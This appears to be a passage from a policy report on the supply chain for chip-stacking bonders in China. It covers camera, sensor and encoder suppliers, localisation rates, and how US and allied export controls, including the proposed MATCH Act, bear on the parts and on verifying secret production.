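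*Hybrid Bonding*, a guide by the German camera maker Basler, argues that alignment tolerances are approaching the limits of conventional imaging and recommends infrared techniques for buried marks. Basler wants to sell such systems and is still working towards an accuracy of around 100 nanometres. Thermocompression bonders don't need infrared techniques because they can use visible light from above and below.

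### Who makes the cameras

Worldwide sales of industrial cameras were 26.2 billion yuan in 2024, including 7.8 billion in China, according to the listing filing that the Chinese camera maker HuaRay published in Hong Kong in January 2026. Gpixel's listing filing of March 2026 covers the image sensors inside such cameras. The competitors are unnamed in both filings, but their descriptions fit the companies in the table. The shares are of 2024 revenue.

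| Product | Company | Home country | World share | Share in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Keyence | Japan | 27.6% | 17.1% |
| Cameras | Teledyne | United States | 12.7% | under 2.3% |
| Cameras | Hikrobot | China | 7.1% | 20.4% |
| Cameras | Basler | Germany | 4.5% | 2.9% |
| Cameras | HuaRay | China | 1.7% | 4.9% |
| Sensors | Sony | Japan | 33.6% | 21.6% |
| Sensors | onsemi | United States | 18.2% | 9.5% |
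| Sensors | Gpixel | China | 15.2% | 25.0% |
| Sensors | Teledyne | United States | 10.9% | 7.3% |
| Sensors | OmniVision | China | 6.3% | 13.4% |

HuaRay and Gpixel each paid the consultancy Frost & Sullivan for these figures, so the exact rankings deserve some caution. Cognex, an American machine-vision firm, is missing from the camera ranking although it is much larger than HuaRay, probably because the ranking puts its products in another category. Daheng Imaging, a Beijing camera maker, isn't in the top five either. Still, only a very large error would change the overall picture, which is that Chinese firms sell more industrial cameras in China than Keyence does and that the leading supplier of industrial sensors there is Chinese. In ordinary two-dimensional cameras, the type a bonder needs, Hikrobot has 27.9 percent of the Chinese market, compared with Basler's 5.5 percent.

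Gpixel's revenue rose 27.3 percent in 2025 to 856.5 million yuan, according to its filing. Aaj TV's *China's newest tech billionaire built fortune on robotics image sensor chips* reports that nearly 80 percent of the company's revenue comes from mainland China. Gpixel designs its sensors but pays other companies to manufacture them, so a foreign government could cut off some of its production if the factory were abroad. A stockpile would largely solve that problem, and the sensors are inexpensive enough to stockpile. Gpixel's filing puts the 2024 price of standard industrial sensors at 75 to 16,800 yuan, so even the most expensive costs about $2,300, a tiny fraction of the price of a bonder.

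SmartSens, a Shanghai sensor firm, is strongest in security cameras, supplying 48.2 percent of the sensors shipped for them worldwide in 2023, according to its *Summary of 2024 Annual Report*. Its 2025 annual report, *2025年年度报告*, lists two technologies that would also suit a bonder. A global shutter exposes all the pixels at once, which avoids distortion when the camera or chip is moving, and extra sensitivity to near-infrared light could help with imaging through thin silicon. In the wider image-sensor market, which consists mostly of phone cameras, China has overtaken South Korea as the second-largest supplier, after Japan, according to Elektroniknet's *CMOS Image Sensor Industry*.

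Software is even harder to control, because a buyer can copy it without sending anything through customs. PatMax, from Cognex, and HALCON, from the German firm MVTec, are well-known programs for finding marks. The bonder in *High-Precision Wafer Bonding Alignment Mark Using Moiré Fringes and Digital Grating* used published methods to find its marks and calibrate its camera, and the free library OpenCV includes versions of both. HuaRay has sold its own vision software since 2018, with more than 100 ready-made functions, according to its company history. A new bonder maker would still need to tune the software for shiny, warped or dirty chips, which probably takes more work than obtaining it.

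### Which optics might be worth watching

Visible-light cameras don't qualify as a second-tier chokepoint because Chinese firms already make them and their sales are too common to stand out. Fifty bonders with three cameras each would need 150 cameras. The world market share of HuaRay, a second-tier firm, implies annual camera sales of about 445 million yuan, or 89,000 cameras at an assumed average price of 5,000 yuan. The 150 cameras would be less than 0.2 percent of that. Cameras also last much longer than bonding heaters, so a secret programme wouldn't have to keep buying them.

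Microscope objectives are a little more specialised. Mitutoyo, which also makes encoders, sells objectives that focus on objects several centimetres away, including one with an NA of 0.28. Reliable market shares for such lenses are hard to find. However, these lenses also fit ordinary inspection microscopes, and a thermocompression bonder doesn't need an exceptional one. A custom lens system for hybrid bonding would be easier to notice, because the buyer would have to discuss alignment marks, wavelengths and tolerances with the supplier. Basler already invites bonder makers to discuss such requirements through feasibility studies.

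One advantage of short-wave infrared sensors is that governments already control many of them, mainly because of their military uses. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, lists two-dimensional infrared sensor arrays whose response peaks between 1.2 and 30 micrometres. Indium gallium arsenide sensors typically peak at about 1.5 micrometres, so many fall within that range. The list also covers cameras containing them. Each member state decides which sales to license. China is not a member, and its institutes have developed indium gallium arsenide sensors for years.

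Licence applications could give inspectors a list of buyers to compare with declared bonder factories. Most of those buyers would not use the cameras for bonding, since factories also use them to inspect solar cells and sort food. The list would also miss any builder that used two visible-light cameras or looked through its 30-micrometre dies with an ordinary silicon camera.

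## Imported parts in bonders assembled in China

Several Chinese firms assemble bonders, and at least two have announced thermocompression machines. The best-documented foreign part in Chinese bonders is the optical encoder. Renishaw has supplied encoders for one Chinese firm's die bonders and another's wafer bonders. The two firms that announced thermocompression machines describe the main assemblies as their own work, but other companies may make the parts inside them.

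### The position in 2022

In *Back-End Electronics Manufacturing Equipment in China and Their Key Components*, published in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that China depended heavily on imports for back-end manufacturing, which covers chip packaging and the assembly of electronic products. They wrote that the Chinese back-end industry had lagged behind its foreign competitors for more than 20 years. American, European and Japanese firms supplied most of the high-end machines. Chinese firms sold 71.7 billion yuan of electronics manufacturing equipment in 2020, about half of China's demand of 138.1 billion yuan. Those figures cover every type of machine, so the Chinese share for bonders could have been much lower or higher.

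Chen and colleagues listed 38 technologies that needed more research, including high-precision hot-press flip-chip bonding (another name for thermocompression bonding) and a fast, precise motion platform with several axes and long travel. The list didn't break the platform down into motors, rails and encoders, so it doesn't show which part was holding Chinese firms back.

The study also offers a reason the dependence lasted. A new machine improves when factories use it, find its faults and send it back to be fixed. Chinese factories bought foreign machines, so Chinese makers had few chances to improve their own this way. Chen and colleagues considered these chances the strongest influence on technological progress. They were arguing for more state support, which gave them a reason to stress weaknesses, but they also reported that dependence on foreign suppliers had fallen considerably over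 the previous ten years.

### PrecisioNext's Loong bonder

PrecisioNext, a company in Dongguan, announced in August 2025 that its Loong thermocompression bonder had completed test samples of CoWoS-L packaging for Chinese AI chips. CoWoS is the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's method of mounting processors and HBM side by side on an interposer, and CoWoS-L is a version that connects them through small silicon bridges. PrecisioNext claims in a press release, *Domestic AI Chip Breakthrough* (EIN Presswire, 2025), that it developed the bonder's motion platform itself and that the machine places chips to within 1 micrometre, heats at 150 °C a second and cools at 50 °C a second.

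The samples are evidence that the machine can join chips, but PrecisioNext gives no yield figures and no record of continuous production. PrecisioNext says the Loong can both mount a finished HBM stack beside a processor and build the stack from 30-micrometre dies, but these are different tasks.

PrecisioNext also claims that the Loong has 25 percent higher throughput than international competitors' machines, which is hard to reconcile with the Loong's heating and cooling rates. To beat Besi's 500 dies an hour per head by 25 percent, a head would need a cycle of about 5.8 seconds. Heating by 200 °C and cooling back down at the Loong's rates takes 5.3 seconds, leaving less than half a second to pick up, align and press each die. PrecisioNext may be comparing the Loong with slower machines, or the Loong may use more heads or a smaller temperature change.

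PrecisioNext doesn't name the maker of any part. A firm can develop a motion platform by designing the frame, carriage and control software, then buying the motors, rails and encoders. It could do the same with the vision system and the heater. The claimed heating rate equals the top rate in Watlow's catalogue, but 150 is a round number and other firms' heaters can probably reach it too, so the match is very weak evidence that the heater is American.

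Two months later PrecisioNext announced the Loong Advance, which uses formic acid to remove oxide from the contacts so that the solder needs no flux. According to *PrecisioNext Launches New Generation Fluxless TCB Equipment* (Photonics Online, 2025), another text from the company, the machine places chips to within ±0.5 micrometres, and PrecisioNext had made prototypes for more than ten customers. In August the company had been aiming for ±0.3 micrometres in its next flux-free machine. It again did not say where the parts came from.

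This omission matters because of PrecisioNext's sales pitch. In its August release, the company warns Chinese buyers that export controls could cut off foreign bonders, and says that ASMPT has already stopped shipping to some Chinese customers. A buyer who takes that warning seriously should also ask about the encoders and heaters, because a foreign government could restrict those too.

### Xinyichang's suppliers

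Much better evidence comes from Xinyichang, a listed company in Shenzhen that makes die bonders for LEDs and, increasingly, for semiconductors. The Shanghai Stock Exchange questioned it about its suppliers in 2024 and again in 2026, and it had to answer publicly. Its machines are far simpler than HBM bonders. In 2025, the semiconductor bonders it sold to its main foreign customers had an average price of at most about 604,000 yuan (roughly $85,000), less than a tenth of SemiAnalysis's price for an advanced thermocompression tool.

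The table combines Xinyichang's replies from 2024 (新益昌, 2024) and 2026, and shows the latest year in which each supplier appeared among the five largest.

| Part | Supplier | Purchases (million yuan) | Share of purchases | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder readheads, scales and discs | Renishaw's Shanghai trading company | 18.0 (2024) | 2.63% | British brand |
| Motors | Nidec Sankyo, Shenzhen | 23.8 (2021) | 2.25% | Japanese-owned firm in China |
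| Linear guides and bearings | A Dongguan firm | 17.9 (2025) | 3.13% | Not given |
| Lenses and lights | A Jiangsu optics firm | 14.9 (2025) | 2.61% | Probably Chinese |
| Magnets | A Shenzhen magnet firm | 16.7 (2024) | 2.43% | Probably Chinese |
| Valves and air cylinders | A Guangzhou firm | 13.5 (2025) | 2.36% | Not given |
| Frames and sheet metal | Two firms in Guangdong | 37.5 (2025) | 6.57% | Probably Chinese |

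The five largest suppliers accounted for only 13 percent of purchases in 2024, so the other 87 percent could include more imports.

Xinyichang has bought from Renishaw since 2012. It said purchases rose in 2023 because its bonders for Mini LEDs, the very small LEDs used in displays, needed more encoder parts. Purchases rose by another third in 2024, from 13.5 to 18.0 million yuan, although revenue from die bonders barely changed. Over the same period, Mini LED machines grew from 30 to 52 percent of that revenue. Xinyichang appears to have needed more British encoders because it was building more of these demanding machines.

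Renishaw dropped out of Xinyichang's five largest suppliers in 2025. The company might have switched to Chinese encoders, but falling sales explain the change just as well. Its die-bonder revenue fell by 27 percent that year. If its purchases from Renishaw fell in proportion, they came to about 13.2 million yuan, slightly less than the 13.5 million it paid its fifth-largest supplier.

That fifth supplier sells valves and air cylinders. Xinyichang's engineers had replaced some Chinese-brand parts to improve performance, so the company bought more from this supplier. Xinyichang doesn't name the new brands, and China's ability to build bonders will not depend on a valve that costs about 75 yuan. Still, a maker under no pressure to buy Chinese parts may move away from them.

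The company told the exchange that it depended on no supplier and had at least two alternative sources for every core part. But the alternatives to Renishaw might be HEIDENHAIN and Mitutoyo, which would help little if Germany and Japan joined Britain in refusing sales. Xinyichang's auditors judged dependence by calculating the largest suppliers' shares of total purchases. An encoder supplier with 2.63 percent of purchases will always look unimportant by that measure, even if no machine can ship without its product.

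Xinyichang gave ordinary commercial reasons for buying more from Renishaw, including quality, price, delivery times and payment terms. The payment terms can't have been a strong reason, since Xinyichang pays Renishaw on delivery but pays its suppliers of guides and sheet metal after 60 or 90 days. The company probably values the encoders more than these reasons suggest.

Its purchases also show how easily an ordinary customer could supply a secret programme. It paid 18.0 million yuan in 2024, or about £2 million. At the £500 to £1,000 per encoder assumed earlier, that would buy 2,000 to 4,000 encoders, at least twice the 1,000 needed for fifty bonders. Some of the money went on discs and scales, and an HBM bonder might need different encoder models. But a government could obtain a useful stock by diverting part of one established customer's orders, and Renishaw would see only normal repeat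 business.

### Other makers' disclosures

Quick Intelligent, a maker of soldering and inspection machines, has finished a prototype thermocompression bonder and is making trial samples with several customers. Its annual report for 2025 lists the bond head, a fast pulse heater, the alignment system and the pickup mechanism for very thin dies among the technologies the company has developed. Most of these have reached customer trials, but the company is still designing some of the alignment systems. Its combined motor drive and controller is at the prototype stage.

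The company numbers its five largest suppliers instead of naming them. Together they accounted for 9.19 percent of its purchases, and the largest accounted for 2.07 percent. Their names might not help much in identifying who makes the bonder's parts, because bonding machines are a small part of the business. All the materials for its die-attach and bonding equipment cost 25.1 million yuan in 2025. A firm that supplied a fifth of those materials would have received about 5 million yuan, less than the 7.8 million that the fifth-largest supplier received. A maker of encoders or heaters could therefore be vital to the bonder and still not be among the top five.

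Quick Intelligent also suggests it could adapt its alignment system for hybrid bonding by changing the magnification of the optics. But a hybrid bonder also needs a better stage and better encoders, so a firm that made its thermocompression bonder mostly from Chinese parts might have to go back to foreign ones for the hybrid version.

U-Precision, the stage maker described earlier, developed its own air-bearing and magnetically levitated stages, and its general manager described their prices as more competitive than those of foreign rivals. But according to the British company Renishaw, U-Precision's stages, wafer bonders and laser annealing machines had Renishaw encoders in 2020. Many of the stages used a steel tape only 0.1 millimetres thick, fixed to granite. That would probably be accurate enough for thermocompression bonding, so U-Precision may have bought the encoders for their reliability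 and speed rather than for extreme accuracy.

Xinyichang's 2024 reply also covers GKG, a competitor that makes LED die bonders. It lists GKG's five largest suppliers for each year from 2019 to 2021, all with Chinese names. The largest in every year was an automation company in Shanghai. Such a company may make its own parts or resell Japanese and German ones, so its location is very weak evidence of where the parts were made.

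| Company | Bonder | What the company or its supplier discloses | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrecisioNext | Thermocompression, with test samples in 2025 | A self-developed motion platform | Makers of the encoders, motors, cameras and heater |
| Quick Intelligent | Thermocompression prototype | Its own bond head, heater and alignment designs; numbered suppliers | Makers of the parts inside those assemblies |
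| Xinyichang | LED and semiconductor die bonders | British encoders; motors from a Japanese-owned firm | Origin of the guides; nationality of the backup suppliers |
| U-Precision | Wafer bonders | British encoders in 2020 | Whether it has switched since |
| GKG | LED die bonders | Names of its largest suppliers, 2019–2021 | Whose brands those suppliers sold |

### Assembled, designed or made at home

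People use "domestic" to describe three different achievements. The first is assembly in China, even if a foreign firm designed the machine and most of the parts came from abroad. A bonder that Singapore-based ASMPT built at its own Chinese plant would qualify. Local assembly gives China trained technicians and perhaps some drawings, but the foreign owner can still withhold parts, software and new designs.

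A machine counts as designed in China if Chinese engineers chose its layout, worked out its error budget and wrote its control software. U-Precision's stages qualify, and the Loong probably does too. Domestic design is valuable because engineers who understand the whole machine can redesign it to work with a worse encoder or a slower motor. A factory that only assembles a foreign design would struggle to do that.

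A machine made from domestic parts also has Chinese encoders, motors, guides, cameras and heaters. None of the bonders in the table clearly meets this standard. Even a machine that did could still depend on imports, since its encoders could contain foreign light sensors and its heaters could be made from imported ceramic powder. A state preparing for an embargo would have to trace each part back to materials that it could make or store.

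Some parts from foreign-owned suppliers may also be made in China. Nidec Sankyo's Shenzhen business makes motors as well as selling them. If it made Xinyichang's motors there, they never crossed a border as finished products and would not appear in Japanese customs records. The Japanese government could still pressure the parent company, but China would have the factory, its workers and its machinery. Renishaw's Shanghai company, by contrast, is an importer, so a ban on British shipments would stop its supply once its stock ran out.

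### Localisation rates

A localisation rate is the percentage of a product that comes from domestic sources. Measured by value, it is

localisation rate = 1 − (cost of imported parts / total value)

The localisation rate depends on what counts as total value. Quick Intelligent sold 49.5 million yuan of die-attach and bonding machines in 2025. The machines cost 30.9 million yuan to make, including 25.1 million for materials. If 5 million yuan of those materials came from abroad, the localisation rate would be 80 percent measured against materials, 84 percent against production cost, or 90 percent against sales. The company could raise the last figure by charging more for the same machines.

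Unrelated purchases can distort the figure too. Xinyichang's biggest purchase in 2023 was 126 million yuan of office space for a research centre. Renishaw's share of all purchases that year was 1.92 percent, but would have been 2.34 percent without the offices. An analyst who used the published share would therefore understate the importance of encoders.

A larger problem is that a part's cost is a poor guide to whether a machine can work without it. Suppose a bonder sells for $1.25 million and its materials cost half of that, about the same proportion as at Quick Intelligent. Twenty encoders at £500 to £1,000 each would cost roughly $13,000 to $27,000, or 2 to 4 percent of the materials. If everything else were Chinese, the localisation rate would be 96 to 98 percent, even though the bonder couldn't place any dies without the encoders.

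Another maker might have a rate of only 85 percent because it imports its granite base, frame and covers. Chinese workshops could replace all of these within months, so its machine would be much less exposed to an embargo despite the lower rate.

The rate can also miss imports that arrive inside a domestic assembly. If a bonder maker pays a Chinese firm 200,000 yuan for a stage with 30,000 yuan of British encoders in it, the buyer's accounts show 200,000 yuan of domestic purchases. The stage maker knows about the encoders, but the bonder maker may not mention them or even ask about them. Counting every purchase from a company registered in China as domestic would be worse, since it would include purchases from Renishaw's Shanghai subsidiary.

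Not every named import is necessarily indispensable. Xinyichang's reliance on Renishaw is good evidence that a commercial maker prefers British encoders, but much weaker evidence that a government would fail without them if it were willing to accept slower ones.

A parts list with the maker and factory of each component would be far more useful than a percentage, especially if it also showed which Chinese substitutes had run in the same machine. The most convincing test would be to fit those substitutes to one of two identical bonders, run both for several months and compare their placement errors, output and rejected stacks. A bonder maker could run this test privately, long before any embargo, and outsiders might first learn the result when it stopped ordering foreign encoders.

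## American and allied export rules on parts for chipmaking tools

A Chinese bonder maker can legally buy most of its foreign parts. American export rules on parts for chipmaking tools focus on front-end tools, which build circuits on a wafer, while most bonders are used in the packaging stage that follows. America's allies restrict fewer parts. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would cut Chinese toolmakers off from nearly all American and allied parts. That might slow them down, but it would also end much of the trade that a verification system would monitor.

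### Rules about the part

The United States keeps a control list of goods that may need an export licence. Many entries cover "specially designed" parts as well as whole machines. A part is specially designed if it is made for use in a controlled machine, unless it is a simple fastener such as a screw or has the same function, performance and fit as a part already in production for an uncontrolled machine. An encoder that fits both a lithography stage and a circuit-board assembler would therefore not count as specially designed for lithography, but a lens made for one model of lithography machine would.

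Most bonder parts would fall outside this definition because they are also used in other machines. A few might meet it, such as a heater plate with vacuum grooves made for one bond head. But a specially designed part is only as tightly controlled as the machine it belongs to, and American controls on bonders are weak.

One old entry on the American list, 3B991, does name some of them. It covers programmable die bonders that place chips to within 10 micrometres and are specially designed for "hybrid integrated circuits", an older term for circuits that combine several components on one base. Besi's thermocompression machine is five times more accurate than that. However, the United States controls items in this entry only for anti-terrorism reasons, so the entry alone doesn't create a licence requirement for China.

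### Rules about the use

A supplier can also need a licence because of what the buyer plans to do. Since October 2022, American suppliers have needed one to send items on the control list to China if they know the buyer will use them to develop or make certain chip tools. The October 2023 rules narrowed this to front-end tools, which turn a blank wafer into a finished one before it is cut into chips. The rules on supplying advanced fabs likewise leave out assembly, testing and packaging, provided these steps don't change the chip's technology level.

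Bonders that stack loose chips therefore appear to fall outside the rule. The case is less clear when memory makers stack dies on a base wafer before cutting it, as in the test stacks described at the start, because a government lawyer could argue that the bonder is working on an unfinished wafer. Even then, the rule would apply only to parts on the control list, and many ordinary motors, heaters and temperature controllers aren't on it.

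The December 2024 rules added HBM and more front-end tools to the controls, but not thermocompression or hybrid bonders. A Chinese company may therefore be unable to buy foreign HBM but able to buy a foreign machine for stacking it. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the American government has made no substantive change to its controls on chipmaking equipment since those rules. Its newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), deals mainly with chips and the data centres that rent out computing power.

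### Rules about the buyer

The Entity List restricts sales to named organisations. For most of them, an American supplier needs a licence to send anything covered by American export law, however ordinary. The same camera or motor may therefore need a licence for one Chinese factory but not for another.

This list restricts toolmakers' access to parts more than any other American rule does. In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) told a House subcommittee that the United States had listed the vast majority of Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment and so blocked component exports to most of the major ones. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, worked on these policies at the White House and the State Department, and so knows how the rules work but also has reason to see them as a success.

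The list identifies companies by name, so it needs constant updating. McGuire pointed out that many subsidiaries of listed chipmakers were missing from it. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a large Chinese maker of DRAM and so an obvious candidate to make HBM, was not on it in November 2025. American staff still faced limits on helping CXMT's advanced fabs, but suppliers of ordinary goods did not face the licence requirement that comes with a listing.

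Under the foreign direct product rule, American law also covers goods made abroad if they result from certain American technology, software or equipment. In December 2024 the United States extended the rule to foreign chipmaking tools on its list and to any equipment bound for certain advanced Chinese fabs. Such a tool falls under the rule if it contains an American-designed component or a chip made with American equipment. McGuire notes that this covers practically every modern tool, because they all contain chips.

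But the rule exempts goods from 33 countries, including Britain, Germany, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Japan. South Korea and Singapore aren't exempt, so a South Korean bonder maker could need an American licence to supply one of the listed fabs. The extended rule covers exports to certain fabs, not to Chinese toolmakers in general, so a South Korean heater maker wouldn't necessarily need a licence to supply a Chinese bonder maker. McGuire therefore wants Commerce to apply the rule to toolmakers too.

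### What allied suppliers can still sell

The Netherlands and Japan tightened their equipment controls in 2023. The new Dutch rules covered certain lithography and deposition machines, and Japan added 23 types of equipment for cleaning, deposition, heat treatment, lithography, etching and inspection. Neither country's new rules named bonders. McGuire testified that allied countries restrict components only if they are specially designed for tools that those countries control for all of China. Firms in allied countries can sell other parts even to Chinese toolmakers that American firms cannot supply.

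This matters a lot because the United States and Japan are the two biggest suppliers of subsystems for chipmaking tools, and toolmakers often design their machines to accept parts from competing firms. A bonder maker that lost access to a Watlow heater could ask Kyocera for one of similar size. It would have to retune the controller but not design a new bonder.

The table shows how the rules would apply if a Chinese firm wanted an ordinary American heater and a British encoder for a thermocompression bonder.

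| Rule | American heater | British encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Specially designed parts | No licence for a bonder part alone | Free to sell |
| Use in front-end tools | Probably outside the rule | Probably outside the rule |
| Entity List | Licence needed if the buyer is listed | Usually free to sell |
| Foreign direct product rule | Already under American law | Outside the rule |
| MATCH Act, as introduced | Denied if the buyer counts as a chip toolmaker | Probably denied to the same buyer |

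Individual models can face other controls because of their performance, as many infrared cameras do. But for the most common bonder parts, whether export rules restrict a sale depends much more on who the buyer is than on the part.

### The MATCH Act

On 2 April 2026, a bipartisan group in the U.S. House of Representatives introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), which would change this by controlling parts in two ways.

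The bill would first create controls on selected equipment for all of China and a few other countries of concern. An item would qualify if it was "semiconductor manufacturing equipment or a component therefor" and no country of concern made it in high volume with capabilities comparable to the global market leader's product. The Commerce and State Departments would decide which items met this test. Some tools would be on the list from the start, including those that etch and fill through-silicon vias, the vertical wires in an HBM stack, but the bill doesn't name bonders.

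The bill's test is whether China can match the best product, but a part is a chokepoint for verification only if China can't make one that is good enough. Most visible-light cameras would probably fail both tests, because Chinese firms already make industrial cameras in large numbers. Encoders are harder to judge. The slow Tsinghua prototype is nowhere near the market leader's product, so a foreign encoder could easily qualify for control under the bill. Yet a secret programme could make do with one like the prototype by building more bond heads.

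The bill's other main control would restrict sales to certain buyers. American firms would have to stop supplying "covered facilities", and allied governments would come under pressure to stop their own firms from doing so. These facilities include any that belong to a maker or developer of chipmaking equipment headquartered in China, or to a firm that has a joint development agreement with such a company. The restriction would apply whether or not China can produce the part, so it would cover even an ordinary camera.

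That control could cover PrecisioNext, Quick Intelligent and the other Chinese bonder makers, but the bill doesn't define "semiconductor manufacturing equipment", so the regulators who write the detailed rules would have to decide whether packaging machines count. The bill is clearly aimed at front-end tools, since all the toolmakers it names are best known for front-end or closely related equipment.

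The bill also defines the goods broadly. It would cover a foreign product with any controlled American content, whereas the usual threshold for exports to China is 25 percent of the product's value. It would also cover a foreign product containing a chip presumably made with American technology. A modern encoder readhead normally contains a chip, so the bill would probably cover Renishaw's and HEIDENHAIN's. A plain strip of steel scale or a ceramic heater has no chip, so the bill might not cover it unless the supplier had used American technology to make it.

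Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching controls. If they didn't, the United States would assert jurisdiction over their exports. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* explains that an administration can currently loosen its chip controls without asking Congress, but it couldn't repeal a ban written into this law.

### Amendments and European opposition

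The sponsors soon began softening the bill. A draft of 16 April dropped a ban on cryogenic etching tools and eased the restrictions on servicing machines already in China, according to Tom's Hardware. Six days later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 36 votes to 8 (the committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026)). The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said the bill would limit China's access to critical "machines and parts" (the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026)).

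In June the bill's main sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, proposed adding a further revision of it to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) differs from the original bill in several ways that affect parts.

| Question | Introduced in April | Amendment offered in June |
|---|---|---|
| How long do allies have? | 150 days, or up to 240 with a waiver | 240 days, or up to 300 with a waiver |
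| What standard must a Chinese product meet? | Comparable to the market leader's | Comparable to American and allied products |
| Does it name tools for through-silicon vias? | Yes | No |
| Does it name types of component to assess? | No | Yes, for front-end tools in particular |
| Does it cover Chinese toolmakers? | Yes | Yes |
| How would officials treat licence applications? | Deny them | Start from a presumption of denial |

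Officials would have to assess components including light sources, radio-frequency power generators, optics, lasers and electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer with electric charge. Encoders, linear motors and bonding heaters aren't named, but the list gives only examples. If officials decided that a named component wasn't a chokepoint, they would have to explain why to Congress.

In this review, officials would ask firms for confidential information and consult allies about which parts China cannot make. They would also write to allied companies that produce the most important equipment and components. The resulting list of parts and suppliers could be useful even to people who oppose the bans, because a verification agency would need much the same list.

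In early December it was still uncertain whether the MATCH Act would become law. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that the Senate's managers planned to include the act in their version of the defence bill. *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, later said the act was too broad and might be delayed until 2027 unless it was changed. The next day, 9 December, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that the House's final defence bill contained the act and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. The April and June texts differ considerably on components, so the act's effect on them will depend heavily on the final wording.

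The Dutch government is trying to stop the act. Its foreign trade minister, Sjoerdsma, and the prime minister promised to do everything possible to get it scrapped, and Sjoerdsma then arranged to visit Washington that week. The government argues that the Netherlands should decide for itself what its companies export. The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, argues that allies should agree on export controls through consultation.

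The argument in Europe is mostly about the lithography firm ASML. 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, reports that China provides about a fifth of ASML's sales and that JPMorgan estimated the proposed controls could reduce its 2028 revenue by 10 percent. An encoder maker has much less at stake in bonders, but a general ban on supplying Chinese toolmakers would affect its sales for every kind of chipmaking machine. Its government would probably object to such a ban for the same reasons.

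### Do controls on components work?

McGuire argues that chipmaking tools are uniquely hard to copy and that denying China components would keep it dependent on foreign tools for longer. In 2023 Chinese toolmakers had 3.2 percent of the world market and 14 percent of their home market. McGuire estimates that a fab using only Chinese tools could probably make chips no better than the 90-nanometre generation, which first went on sale in 2004.

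The House Select Committee on competition with China also called for stronger controls in its October 2025 report, *Selling the Forges of the Future*, and McGuire endorsed all its recommendations. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, favours controls on components as well. One of the committee's proposals would control every tool that can process 300-millimetre wafers, the size memory makers use. It might therefore cover a bonder that stacks dies directly on a wafer, even without mentioning packaging.

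McGuire's case is much stronger for lithography than for bonding. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts, and ASML's chief executive has said China is 10 to 15 years from making one as good as the company's best. A thermocompression bonder has perhaps twenty encoders and a few bond heads, and Chinese firms have already announced working machines. Cutting off foreign parts would probably delay those firms by much less than 10 years.

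*The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, a 2024 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), warns that controls encourage Chinese buyers to replace American suppliers with Chinese or other foreign ones. The American firms would then lose sales and have less money for research, while their rivals would gain customers and experience. Customers may not return even if the government later lifts the controls, because switching back would mean testing new parts in their machines again, which takes time.

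Some evidence from chip packaging supports this. Both PrecisioNext and the Chinese state laboratory that built a die bonder have cited the risk of losing foreign machines as a reason for having Chinese ones. But Xinyichang increased its purchases from Renishaw by a third in 2024, two years after the first broad American controls. British suppliers were still free to sell, and fear of future controls was evidently not enough to make the company give up good encoders.

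Another CSIS paper from 2024, Gregory Allen's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, disputes the cost to American firms. China was trying to replace foreign chipmaking equipment long before 2022, so its progress can't all be blamed on the controls. American toolmakers' sales in China also remained high. The three largest sold more than $20 billion of tools there in 2024, by McGuire's figures, and about $19 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

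Those sales are inconclusive, because customers who fear a ban may buy more now while preparing to do without the supplier later. McGuire reports that China bought 90 of ASML's immersion lithography machines in 2024, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. Some of that growth came from new factories, but McGuire describes it as stockpiling.

Both sides can also cite the Select Committee's comparison of American and allied firms. Between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese companies that American firms couldn't supply, while their overall revenue from China grew by 50 percent. McGuire concludes that allies must adopt the same controls as the United States. A critic could reply that the figures show American suppliers being designed out. Both sides probably agree that one country's controls mainly move the trade elsewhere, but they disagree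 about whether all the supplier countries can keep the same controls in place, and for how long.

Comparing Chinese toolmakers before and after the United States listed them would provide better evidence. If listed firms replaced American parts much faster than similar unlisted firms, the controls would account for much of the replacement. Sales totals can't show this because they combine whole machines with parts, and stockpiling with normal use.

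### Denial and monitoring

Governments can deny sales of a part or monitor them. Denial works best when the buyer cannot replace the part. Under monitoring, governments allow the sale but record the buyer and the use. This depends on honest buyers continuing to buy, because records of their normal orders help inspectors recognise unusual ones.

A full ban would remove most of those records. Chinese bonder makers would have no reason to apply for licences that officials were almost certain to refuse. They would look for Chinese parts or buy foreign ones through intermediaries, and neither kind of purchase would appear in even an honest supplier's customer list. Their purchases would also fund the development of Chinese encoders. Once one of these had proved reliable in commercial bonders, a secret programme could buy it too, without appearing in foreign suppliers' records.

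Announcing a ban before it takes effect gives customers time to stockpile parts. At the prices assumed earlier, a customer that kept ordering encoders at Xinyichang's 2024 rate would receive about 1,300 to 2,600 of them during the 240 days that the June amendment gives allies to act. That is more than enough for fifty secret bonders. Both versions of the MATCH Act require officials who extend the deadline to report on what they are doing to prevent stockpiling.

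Denying exports can also remove people who might notice something wrong. Allied companies keep staff at advanced Chinese fabs, including those run by the chipmaker SMIC and by Huawei, to maintain their machines. American companies withdrew theirs because of the servicing ban. Asking these engineers to spy would probably get them expelled. But under an agreement that China had signed, a supplier's service records could help confirm how many machines a factory had and whether they were running.

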